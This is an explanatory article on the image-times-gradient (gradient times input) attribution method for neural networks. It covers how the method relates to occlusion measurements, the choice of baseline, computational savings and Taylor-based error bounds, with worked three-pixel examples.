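# Image times gradient as an estimate of each pixel's contribution to a neural network activation

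## Measuring a pixel's contribution by setting it to zero

The image-times-gradient product estimates how much each pixel of an image contributes to a number that a neural network computes from that image. Researchers use such estimates to find out which parts of an image a network's answer depends on, for example whether a network that labels a photograph "dog" responds to the dog or to the lawn behind it. The product is meant to predict the result of a slower, more direct measurement, in which researchers set a pixel to zero, run the network again and record how far the number falls.

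### Images, layers and activations

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one number in a greyscale image, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and three in a colour image, for red, green and blue. Many image networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a colour input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. We write x for the whole image and xᵢ for its i-th pixel.

A neural network turns these numbers into an answer through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then computes max(0, z), which keeps the sum z if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before. Training adjusts the weights and biases automatically using many labelled examples, and they stay fixed afterwards. In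 most image networks the early layers are convolutional, meaning that each unit covers only a small window of the grid and the same weights are applied across the whole picture. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained such a network on 1.3 million photographs. Its first layer has 96 sets of weights, each covering a window of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so each unit adds up 147 products. The eighth and last layer gives a probability for every class of object.

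The activation, written a(x), is the number that a chosen unit outputs for the picture x. The unit may be the one for "dog" at the end of the network or any unit in the middle. One computation of the network from pixels to output is a forward pass. With these terms the measurement takes one line:

measured drop of pixel i = a(x) − a(x with xᵢ = 0)

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* and call it Occlusion-1. For colour pictures, they set all three values of a pixel to zero together. A positive drop means that the pixel was raising the activation, and a negative drop means that setting the pixel to zero raises the activation.

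As an example, a network with two hidden units takes a picture with three pixels, x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 1. One unit outputs u = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the other outputs v = max(0, x₂ − 2x₃), and the activation is a = 2u + v.

| Pixel set to zero | u | v | a | Measured drop | Drop if the ReLUs were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 3 | | |
| first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| second | 4 | 0 | 8 | −5 | −3 |
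| third | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Without the ReLUs, the activation would be the weighted sum 2x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃, and each pixel's drop would be its weight times its value, with no need to run the network again. With the ReLUs, setting the first pixel to zero lowers the sum inside the first unit from 1 to −3. The ReLU replaces that −3 with zero, so the activation drops by less than half the 8 that the weighted sum predicts. Setting the second pixel to zero shuts off the other unit instead, so the second pixel's drop can't be worked out from the first's. Real networks have many thousands of such units stacked in layers, and each altered picture may switch a different set of them on or off, so finding the exact drop for each pixel takes a separate forward pass.

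### One forward pass per pixel

A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so measuring the drop in activation for every pixel takes 50,176 forward passes on altered pictures and one on the original. Measuring a separate drop for each colour value takes 150,528 altered pictures. A full forward pass computes every unit's activation, so the same passes can give the drops for any number of units, but each new picture needs its own set of passes.

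Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, cite a case in which one image needed 500,000 re-runs, which took an hour on a graphics processor. At that speed, about 139 passes a second, the 50,176 single-pixel runs would take six minutes for one picture and 100 hours for a thousand. Newer hardware would shorten these times, but newer networks are often larger and so take longer to run.

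The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can process many altered pictures at once, as a batch. This takes less time, but the number of multiplications stays the same because every picture still goes through every layer. Many of those multiplications can be avoided, since altered pictures share nearly all their pixels with the original and most of the intermediate results are therefore identical. Nakandala and colleagues built a tool that stores the original's intermediate results and recomputes only the region that a change can reach. It gave exact answers up to five times faster than batching alone. The speedup is limited because that region widens from layer to layer, and in the last layers of many networks every unit depends on the whole picture. Even with this tool, twice as many pixels need twice as many runs.

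Re-running the network for every covered region can be slow in practice. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) timed this in *Beyond Occlusion*, using a network that detects prostate cancer in microscope slides. Covering regions in turn took 1.06 seconds per tile of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 27 minutes for a slide of 1,499 tiles, while four methods that need only a single pass took between one and three minutes per slide. To avoid such delays, *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) predicts the altered outputs from the slope of the network's function at the original image instead of re-running the network.

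Measuring contributions directly takes more computation, but it requires only running the network on altered images and reading the result. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, points out that it therefore works even for networks that have no derivatives, and for commercial services that let users submit an image and see the result but not the network's internals.

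### Grey patches in place of single pixels

Covering part of an image and re-running the network is called occlusion, and its use in image networks goes back to Zeiler and Fergus. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) treats their experiment as the prime example of methods that modify the input. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and, for each placement, recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity of one feature map (the outputs of one set of weights at all its positions) in the fifth layer.

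In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer lost most of its activity when the square covered some lettering on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Two activations in the same network can depend on different parts of the same picture, so a pixel's contribution is always to a particular activation.

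Setting whole patches to zero also reduces the number of runs. Non-overlapping squares of 14 by 14 pixels cover a 224 by 224 picture in 256 runs, and squares of 32 by 32 pixels cover it in 49. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that the computation falls by a factor equal to the patch's area, while the map gets coarser. The drop in activation for a 32 by 32 square is a single value for 1,024 pixels and doesn't show which of them mattered. Overlapping the squares recovers some detail but takes more runs. In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, part of a university-level course on deep learning, Fleuret moves a 32 by 32 square two pixels at a time, which takes 97 × 97 = 9,409 runs on a 224 by 224 picture. His maps highlight a dog's head and an elephant's ears, but in a photograph of a penguin they highlight the ice.

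Patch size affects which parts of the image appear important, as well as how sharp the map is. When Ancona and colleagues repeated the measurement on one photograph with grey squares of several sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares. *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition*, an article in the magazine The Gradient, gives part of the reason. In its example, masking one cell of a three-by-three grid over a dog cut the network's confidence from 95% to 67%, but with a much finer grid, masking any one cell may barely change the confidence because neighbouring cells carry much of the same information. In general, the drop from masking a patch does not equal the sum of the drops from masking each of its pixels separately.

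### What zero stands for

In raw pixel values zero is black, but networks seldom receive raw values. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted from each pixel its average over all the training images, which left values between roughly −128 and 128, so zero was the average colour at that position. A common method today, described in *Mask What Matters* (2026), subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by the standard deviation. If a channel runs from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −2 and zero is a mid-tone. Setting a pixel to zero in the input to such a network makes it roughly the average colour, which is a dull grey for most collections of photographs.

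Zero serves here as the baseline, the value that stands for an absent pixel. Networks of this kind cannot leave a pixel out, so some value has to fill its place, and any such value is also a colour that a real pixel might have. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A pixel that already equals the baseline always has a measured drop of zero, so if the baseline is black, the black fur of a cat has a measured contribution of zero. Setting a pixel to zero can also add something to the image. Ancona and colleagues scaled a set of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1. Zero is halfway between the two, so "removing" a background pixel adds a faint dot of ink.

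They defend using zero on the grounds that an all-zero input is close to neutral. In a ReLU network with zero biases, an all-zero image produces an output of exactly zero for every class, and they found that the output was often near zero even in networks with biases. They call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". To see why it is arbitrary, suppose we add the same constant to every pixel of every image and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's output for each image stays the same, but zero now represents a different colour, so the measured drops change. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, recounts that Kindermans and colleagues did this with several attribution methods and found that the explanations changed although the predictions did not.

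Researchers have tried many other baselines. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares eleven, including the average colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, random noise and the image's own pixels in shuffled order. The choice affects the results. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 244 photographs of known objects, replacing one 14 by 14 patch at a time. It counted how often replacing a background patch changed the score for the object's class more than replacing the median object patch did. This happened for 22.4% of background patches with a constant grey, 18.5% with a blur and 16.2% with a baseline that keeps the coarse colours but removes fine detail. Some of those background patches may well matter to the classifier, as the ice did in the penguin photograph. But the network and the photographs were the same in all three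 conditions, so the gap of about six percentage points between the highest and lowest rates comes from the baseline alone.

### Pictures unlike any in training

Replacing part of a dog's face with a flat grey square adds edges that were not in the photo. Changing a single pixel can also add a sharp contrast, such as a black dot in a bright sky, and many units in the first layers of an image network respond to sharp contrasts. The measured drop in activation then combines the loss of the pixel's contribution with the effect of the added contrast. The network was not trained on such pictures, so there is little reason to expect its output on them to be sensible. Krebs and colleagues mention artefacts of this kind as a known weakness of methods that overwrite regions with a fixed value. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists unnatural altered inputs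 as a common failure mode.

One response is to retrain the network on pictures with pixels removed, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Krebs and colleagues describe a test of this type, called Remove and Retrain, and point out that the outline of the blanked region can reveal what was there, and the retrained network learns to use it. Retraining also produces a second network with different weights, although the aim was to measure contributions in the original network.

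Another reply is to fill the gap with values that are likely given the rest of the picture and average the activation over them. This keeps the altered pictures natural, but it requires a model of how likely each filling is, which Sarpong and Commey consider a difficult estimation problem in itself. Ancona and colleagues judged the version for image patches to be extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed baseline. The method also measures something different from the effect of setting a pixel to zero. A single pixel's neighbours usually determine its colour almost completely, so a likely filling would be nearly the same colour, and the drop in activation would be close to zero for almost every individual pixel. One can regard this as the right answer, because the network loses hardly any information, or as proof that the method is useless for single pixels.

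No experiment can settle which of these is the true contribution because, as *Saliency Maps* notes, there is no ground truth to check an explanation against. Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that every attribution method rests on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent. The drop measured with a zero baseline is one definition of contribution among several. It is still the difference between the network's outputs on two given pictures, so an estimate of it can be right or wrong even if one rejects zero as a stand-in for absence.

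## The image-times-gradient product and what it saves

The image-times-gradient product, which most papers call gradient times input, avoids the 50,176 extra forward passes for a 224 by 224 picture. It predicts the effect of setting each pixel to zero from the gradient at the original picture, which is the rate at which the activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. The prediction assumes that this rate stays the same until the pixel reaches zero.

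### From a slope to a predicted drop

The derivative of the activation with respect to pixel i, written ∂a/∂xᵢ, is the change in the activation divided by the change in the pixel, in the limit of very small changes. If raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.03, the derivative is about 3. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all pixels, evaluated at the actual image.

A small change δ to pixel i therefore changes the activation by about δ times the derivative:

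a(x with xᵢ + δ in place of xᵢ) ≈ a(x) + δ × ∂a/∂xᵢ

This is a Taylor expansion cut off after its first-order term. For a smooth function, the omitted terms contain δ², δ³ and higher powers, which shrink faster than δ itself as the change gets smaller. Setting the pixel to zero is a change of δ = −xᵢ, so

a(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ a(x) − xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ

The measured drop is a(x) minus the left-hand side. Rearranging gives the estimate:

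predicted drop of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ

A second derivation, which researchers used as early as 1988, attaches a gate mᵢ to each pixel. The network receives mᵢxᵢ instead of xᵢ, so mᵢ = 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and mᵢ = 0 sets it to zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of the activation with respect to the gate, taken at mᵢ = 1, is xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ. Closing the gate changes mᵢ by −1, so the predicted drop in the activation equals this derivative, which is the same product as before. The product includes the factor xᵢ because closing the gate changes the pixel's value by −xᵢ. One gate can also multiply several values, such as the three colour values of a pixel. Its derivative is then the sum of their three products, which is the predicted drop for the whole pixel.

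If the baseline is some other value bᵢ, removing the pixel changes it by bᵢ − xᵢ, and the estimate becomes

predicted drop of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂a/∂xᵢ

The gradient is taken at the original picture, so it doesn't depend on the baseline. Trying another baseline takes one subtraction and one multiplication per pixel value, with no further passes through the network. Measuring each pixel's contribution directly for the eleven baselines compared in *Back to the Baseline* would take at least 551,936 altered pictures for a single photograph.

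The saving is even larger when one averages over likely replacement values. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, draw these values from a distribution fitted to the hidden region's surroundings. Measuring the average takes one forward pass per draw. The first-order version needs only one calculation, because the average of (xᵢ − v) × ∂a/∂xᵢ over all draws v is (xᵢ − μ) × ∂a/∂xᵢ, where μ is the mean of the distribution. This estimate ignores the spread of the draws, which can affect the measured average when the activation doesn't change linearly between them.

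### A three-pixel example

Take a picture with pixels x = (4, 1, 2) and a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) = ReLU(3) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₃ − 1) = ReLU(1) = 1

a = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

Both sums are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. While they stay positive, the activation is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 2) − (x₁ − x₃ − 1), which simplifies to x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 3. The gradient is the list of coefficients, (1, 2, 1).

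| Pixel set to zero | Value | Derivative | Product (predicted drop) | h₁ after | h₂ after | a after | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| third | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The estimates for the second and third pixels are exact. The estimate for the first pixel is 4 instead of 5, because setting that pixel to zero turns off both hidden units, so the slope at the original picture no longer applies. Computing the measured column took four forward passes, one on the original picture and three on altered ones, while the product column took one forward and one backward pass.

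The errors can be much larger than this. In the earlier example with a = 2u + v and the picture (4, 3, 1), the gradient is (2, −1, −2) and the products are 8, −3 and −2. These are the drops the network would have without its ReLUs. The measured drops were 2, −5 and −2, so the product overstates the first pixel's contribution fourfold but gets the third right.

### The gradient without the image

Researchers used gradients to find important pixels before they used the product of image and gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a class score, the number that a classifier computes for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. They started with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network's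 score isn't a weighted sum, so they replaced it with its first-order approximation around the picture, in which the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Their map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values.

This map measures sensitivity, which can differ a lot from contribution even when the score really is a weighted sum. A pixel with weight 5 and value 1 adds 5 to the sum, while a pixel with weight 0.1 and value 200 adds 20. The first pixel has the larger gradient, but setting the second to zero lowers the score more. Simonyan and colleagues describe their own map in terms of sensitivity, saying that a large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. Covert and Lee (2022) note in *Propagation-based explanations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, that sensitivity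 to a feature is not necessarily related to what happens when one removes it.

The two maps also disagree about which pixel is most important in the three-pixel example. The gradient (1, 2, 1) is largest at the second pixel, while the product (4, 2, 2) and the measured drop (5, 2, 2) are largest at the first. The product is an amount of activation, so it can be compared directly with a measured drop, whereas the gradient is activation per unit of pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues also took absolute values, so their map doesn't separate pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it.

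Gradients alone can still help locate an object. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps to start a colour-segmentation algorithm, drew a box around the resulting outline, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, not on the object locations supplied with the challenge. The result supports using gradients to find objects. The challenge didn't involve removing pixels, so the result doesn't show whether a pixel's derivative matches the effect of removing that pixel.

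Kim, Cho and Chung argue in *One-Step Pixel-Level Perturbation-Based Saliency Detector* that any single change to a pixel can understate its importance, so they prefer measuring sensitivity to removing pixels. If the object in a photograph is mostly dark, making its pixels darker may hardly affect the classification. Their method combines the derivatives for red, green and blue over a small neighbourhood into one number that reflects changes in every colour direction. This is a reasonable way to identify which pixels could affect the output. But predicting a measured drop requires the direction and size of the change, which the baseline fixes, and averaging over other directions discards that information.

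### How the product entered the literature

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) introduced the product to image explanation in *Not Just A Black Box*, mainly as one of the baselines for their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They state in the introduction that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, and they identify the product as the first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero.

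Their evidence for the improvement is a set of example maps. They trained a VGG16 network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel pictures in 200 classes, and placed maps of the absolute gradient, the positive products and the positive DeepLIFT scores next to the original pictures. They report no measured drops in the activation for these pictures, so "improved" refers to how the maps look. This is weak evidence because multiplying by the picture copies some of its shapes into the map, which would make even a poor gradient look more like the object. The Taylor argument is a better reason to use the product, and one can test it by removing pixels.

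Shrikumar and colleagues also showed that the product gives the same result as layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing method that seems to have little to do with derivatives. This method starts with the activation and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to how much each one added to the sum. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. In the three-pixel example the activation is 5 = 6 − 1, so the first hidden unit receives 6 and the second receives −1. The first hidden unit's value of 3 consists of 4 from the first pixel, 1 from the second and −2 from the bias, so its share of 6 splits into 8, 2 and −4. The second hidden unit's value of 1 consists of 4 from the first pixel, −2 from the third and −1 from the bias, so its share of −1 splits into −4, 2 and 1. The totals for the three pixels are 8 − 4 = 4, 2 and 2, the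 same as their image-times-gradient products.

The results match because each hidden unit's value appears once as a factor, when the unit receives its share, and once as a divisor, when it passes the share on, so it cancels. This leaves the pixel's value times the weights on the path to the activation, and the gradient consists of those weights. The proof requires every unit to be piecewise linear, as a ReLU is, and the biases to count as part of each sum. The equivalence doesn't cover other versions of relevance propagation, which use different rules for dividing the shares.

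### Why one backward pass gives every derivative

One could measure the slopes by nudging each pixel slightly and running the network again, but this would take as many runs as setting each pixel to zero. The backward pass avoids the extra runs by starting from the activation. In the three-pixel example it goes through these steps:

1. The derivative of the activation with respect to itself is 1.
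2. Since a = 2h₁ − h₂, the derivative with respect to h₁ is 2 and with respect to h₂ it is −1.
3. Both ReLUs had positive sums in the forward pass, so both derivatives carry over unchanged to those sums. A ReLU with a negative sum would have replaced its derivative with zero, because a small change to a negative sum leaves the output at zero.
4. Each pixel adds up, over the hidden units that it feeds, its weight times that unit's derivative. The first pixel gets 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1, the second gets 1 × 2 = 2, and the third gets (−1) × (−1) = 1.

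The pass computes the numbers 2 and −1 once, and all three pixels use them. In a deep network, a huge number of paths lead from one pixel to the activation. The pixel's derivative is the product of the weights along each path, summed over the paths on which every ReLU is on. The pass computes this sum without listing the paths. The derivatives for one layer contain everything about the layers above that is needed to compute the derivatives for the layer below, so one step per layer covers every pixel.

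Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to find the derivative of the network's error with respect to every weight. Covert and Lee explain that to compute the gradient for a picture, backpropagation starts from the chosen output instead of the error and continues one step past the first layer's weights, to the pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues list the backward rule for each common layer type. In a convolutional layer, the derivatives pass through another convolution with the same weights in flipped order. A ReLU passes a derivative back only where its input in the forward pass was positive. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each small window, and in the backward pass the whole derivative goes to the position that held this value. The ReLU and max-pooling rules depend on values from the forward pass, so the forward pass has to run first.

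These rules leave little room for variation, because the product estimates the measured drop only if the backward signal is the true derivative. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier sent signals backwards through their network to show which patterns excite a given unit. According to Simonyan and colleagues, that procedure matches the gradient in every type of layer except the ReLU, where it sets negative signals to zero, whatever the forward input was. In the three-pixel example, this would change the −1 at the second hidden unit to zero. The pixels would then receive (2, 2, 0) instead of (1, 2, 1), and multiplying by the picture would give 8, 2 and 0.

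### The cost of the backward pass

For any function built from additions and multiplications, the forward and backward passes together take at most five times as many operations as the forward pass alone, however many inputs (here, pixels) the function has. Suppose one step of the forward pass is c = p × q. The derivative with respect to p is the derivative with respect to c times q, and the derivative with respect to q is the derivative with respect to c times p. Computing both takes two multiplications, plus at most two additions to combine the results with contributions from other steps. An addition in the forward pass requires at most two additions in the backward pass. Each forward operation therefore adds at most four backward operations, which gives the factor of five. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a general bound of this kind in 1983.

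For most image networks, the computation required is well below this bound. Nearly all the work in a convolutional network is multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a sum. Nakandala and colleagues attribute 90% or more of the computation to the convolutional layers, and count 15 billion of these multiply-and-add steps for one picture in VGG16. Explaining a picture requires only the derivative with respect to the input, because the weights are fixed. For each forward step, the backward pass then does one multiplication by the same weight and one addition, so it takes about as much computation as another forward pass. Training also needs the derivatives with respect to the weights, which doubles the work of the backward pass to about two forward passes. Software that computes the weight derivatives when explaining a picture does this extra work unnecessarily.

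If the backward pass takes as much computation as one forward pass, the product takes the equivalent of two forward passes. Measuring every pixel takes 50,177, so the saving is about 25,000-fold. If the backward pass takes as much as two forward passes, the saving is about 16,700-fold. Multiplying the image by the gradient adds 150,528 operations, which is negligible next to the network's 15 billion. The gradient also includes a separate derivative for each colour value, so the saving triples if one wants the drop in activation for each value separately.

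Kim and colleagues timed the gradient on two networks. They computed it for 227.9 pictures a second on ResNet-50, in batches of 64, and for 80.0 a second on ViT-Base, a transformer, in batches of 32. The ResNet-50 rate is equivalent to 4.4 milliseconds per picture. If a gradient takes as long as two forward passes, the same hardware could do about 456 forward passes a second on ResNet-50, and measuring all the pixels of one picture would take about 110 seconds. For a thousand pictures, the product would take 4.4 seconds and the measurement about 31 hours.

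The backward pass needs more memory per picture than a forward pass. In a forward pass, the computer can delete a layer's outputs once the following layers have used them. The backward pass depends on which ReLUs were on and which positions held the maximum in the pooling layers, so the computer must keep a record of each layer until the backward pass reaches it. A single layer with 64 feature maps of 224 by 224 has 3.2 million outputs, or about 13 megabytes at four bytes each, and a deep network has dozens of layers. One bit per ReLU would be enough for the gradient with respect to the picture, but software usually stores the full outputs because training needs them. If memory is short, the software can store only some layers and recompute the others when it reaches them, which takes at most about one extra forward pass. Memory is seldom a problem for a single picture. Measuring drops also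 needs more memory if one runs the altered pictures in large batches.

### Where the saving is smaller

The figure of 25,000 applies when a researcher measures one activation pixel by pixel over a whole picture and runs every altered picture through the network from scratch. Few researchers do this. The table gives the saving for some more common cases, counting the original picture in each.

| What one measures | Forward passes | Saving if the backward pass costs one forward pass | Saving if it costs two |
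|---|---|---|---|
| every pixel, 224 by 224 | 50,177 | 25,000 | 16,700 |
| 16 by 16 patches, moved 4 pixels at a time | about 2,700 | 1,350 | 900 |
| 16 by 16 patches, side by side | 197 | 99 | 66 |
| every pixel that a unit with an 11 by 11 window can see | 122 | 61 | 41 |

Measuring patches instead of single pixels saves the most measurement time. A grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, covers the whole picture, and measuring them all takes about 100 times as long as computing the estimate. For a single picture, that may mean waiting a second instead of a few milliseconds. If a map at that resolution is enough, there is little reason to use the estimate unless there are a great many pictures.

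The last row concerns units in the early layers. Each responds only to a limited window of the picture, its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. After five convolutional layers with 3 by 3 windows that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 11 by 11 pixels. The other 50,055 pixels have a measured drop of exactly zero, so they don't need testing, and the 121 remaining runs can use a small crop of the picture. The full saving applies only to units that respond to the whole picture, such as the class scores.

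Occlusion can also reuse work from the original picture, as Nakandala and colleagues do in their tool, Krypton. They compared it with ordinary batched runs, using a 16 by 16 patch moved four pixels at a time. Krypton was 5.4 times faster on a CPU and 3.9 times faster on a GPU for VGG16, and 2.1 and 1.6 times faster for ResNet18. For Inception3, it was 1.5 times faster on the CPU but ran at 0.7 times the normal speed on the GPU. VGG16 gains the most because its windows are small, so the region affected by a patch grows slowly, by two pixels in width for each 3 by 3 layer. The region grows faster in Inception3, and the network's many branches make partial updates inefficient on a GPU.

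Two shortcuts make Krypton faster but no longer exact. One stops the affected region from growing beyond a set fraction of the layer, because changes near the region's edge are usually small. The other makes a coarse map first and refines only the regions with the largest drops. With both shortcuts, the largest speed-ups were 34.5 times on the ordinary processor and 16 times on the graphics processor, for VGG16 on scans of the retina. Even with the 34.5-fold speed-up, the 2,700 runs that this patch size requires would take about 40 times as long as the gradient. Both methods are then approximations, so the choice between them depends on accuracy as well as speed.

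The product can take more computation than measuring patches when one wants to explain many activations. The 197 forward passes give the patch drops for every unit at once, but the product needs a separate backward pass for each activation. For all 1,000 class scores of an ImageNet classifier, it takes one forward and 1,000 backward passes. This is about 50 times fewer passes than measuring every pixel, but about five times as many as measuring the 196 patches.

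Work outside the network can also cancel much of the saving. Uchiyama and colleagues compared measured and first-order versions of their video method, which moves each patch along with the motion in the video. The first-order version reduced the time per video from 0.728 to 0.302 seconds with 196 patches, and from 2.548 to 1.028 seconds with 784. It was about 2.4 times faster in both cases, but if time depended only on the number of passes, it would have been about 100 and 400 times faster. The passes can't account for most of the remaining time, because Grad-CAM, another method that needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, took only 0.021 seconds on the same network. The remaining time also more than tripled when the number of patches quadrupled, so most of it is probably spent on each patch, in steps such as following the motion, combining patches that move together and estimating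 the replacement values. The plain product for a photograph has none of these steps, so its running time should be close to that of the two passes.

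## How large a change to one pixel the estimate can bear

The slope of the activation may change as a pixel moves to zero, but the image-times-gradient product uses only the slope at the actual image. Ancona and colleagues give an exact formula for the measured drop that takes this into account:

measured drop of pixel i = xᵢ × (average of ∂a/∂xᵢ as pixel i alone moves between 0 and xᵢ)

All other pixels keep their values during the move. The formula follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating a function's slope over an interval gives the function's total change. It also holds for ReLU networks, because the activation is continuous even though its slope jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

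The product has the same form, with the slope at the image in place of the average slope. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

predicted drop − measured drop = xᵢ × (slope at the image − average slope)

In the three-pixel example, the product predicted a drop of 4 for the first pixel, but the measured drop was 5. With the other two pixels fixed at 1 and 2, the activation is 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − 3). As the first pixel falls from 4 to 0, the slope is 1 between 4 and 3, where both units are on, 2 between 3 and 1, where only the first is on, and 0 below 1, where both are off. Multiplying each slope by the length of its interval gives a total drop of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 5. The average slope is therefore 1.25, while the product uses the slope at the image, which is 1. The table shows the error when the pixel is lowered only part of the way to 0.

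| First pixel lowered from 4 to | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The error is largest at 1 and then shrinks, because the slope of 0 on the last stretch partly offsets the slope of 2 before it. An estimate can therefore be accurate even if the slope changed.

For a ReLU network, the measured drop equals the product plus one correction per switch. Each correction is the change in slope at the switch times the pixel's remaining distance to zero. Here the product is 4, and the slope rises by 1 with a distance of 3 left, then falls by 2 with a distance of 1 left, so the drop is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. For the same change in slope, a switch close to the pixel's actual value requires a larger correction than one close to zero.

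### Curvature

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, and their slope changes gradually. Suppose it changes by at most M per unit of pixel value anywhere between 0 and xᵢ, which means that the second derivative ∂²a/∂xᵢ² never exceeds M in size. When the pixel has moved a distance d from its actual value, the slope differs from the slope at the image by at most M × d. The distance d averages |xᵢ|/2 over the whole path, so the average slope lies within M|xᵢ|/2 of the slope at the image. Multiplying by the size of xᵢ gives the bound on the error:

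|predicted drop − measured drop| ≤ M × xᵢ² / 2

Doubling the change to a pixel doubles the predicted drop but quadruples the bound on the error. For the activation x² at x = 3, the error equals this bound. The slope there is 6, and the second derivative is 2 everywhere. Lowering the pixel to 2.9 gives a predicted drop of 0.6 and a measured drop of 0.59, an error of less than 2%. Lowering it to 2 gives a predicted drop of 6 and a measured drop of 5. Setting it to zero gives a predicted drop of 18 and a measured drop of 9, so the product of pixel value and gradient is twice the true value.

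With a baseline b, the change is xᵢ − b and the bound becomes M(xᵢ − b)²/2. The error bound is therefore smallest for pixels close to the baseline, but their measured drops are usually small anyway. In a channel that runs from −2 (black) to 2 (white), replacing a white pixel with black changes it twice as much as replacing it with mid-grey, so the bound is four times as large for the same M.

For the sigmoid function, which turns a score z into a probability between 0 and 1, such a bound is useful only when removing the pixel changes the score by a small amount. The sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds 0.097 in size, so if removing a pixel lowers the score by p, the error in the probability is at most about 0.048 × p². If the score falls from 1 to 0, the product gives a drop in probability of 0.197, and the measured drop is 0.231. If the score falls from 5 to 0, the product gives 0.033,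 and the measured drop is 0.493. The bound on the error is then 1.2, which is more than the whole range of a probability. Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2016 paper by explaining the value before the final sigmoid or softmax (the function that turns a list of class scores into probabilities).

The second derivative can't be used to bound the estimate's error in a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps when a ReLU switches on or off. Between these jumps the second derivative is zero, so computing it at the image doesn't reveal an error, however large.

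### When the estimate is exact

The estimate is exact if the slope stays constant between zero and the pixel's value. The slope is always constant when the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, but the estimate can also be exact for single pixels in other cases. For example, if the activation is x₁ × x₂, its slope with respect to x₁ is x₂ whatever the value of x₁, and vice versa. Multiplying either pixel by its slope therefore gives the exact drop in activation from setting that pixel alone to zero.

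A ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum as long as no unit switches. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that if every ReLU is in the same state at the changed image as at the original, the network is linear all the way between them, so one only has to check the changed image. This is because each first-layer unit's sum changes at a constant rate as the pixel changes, so a sum with the same sign at both images keeps that sign in between. With no switches in the first layer, the sums in the second layer also change at a constant rate, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

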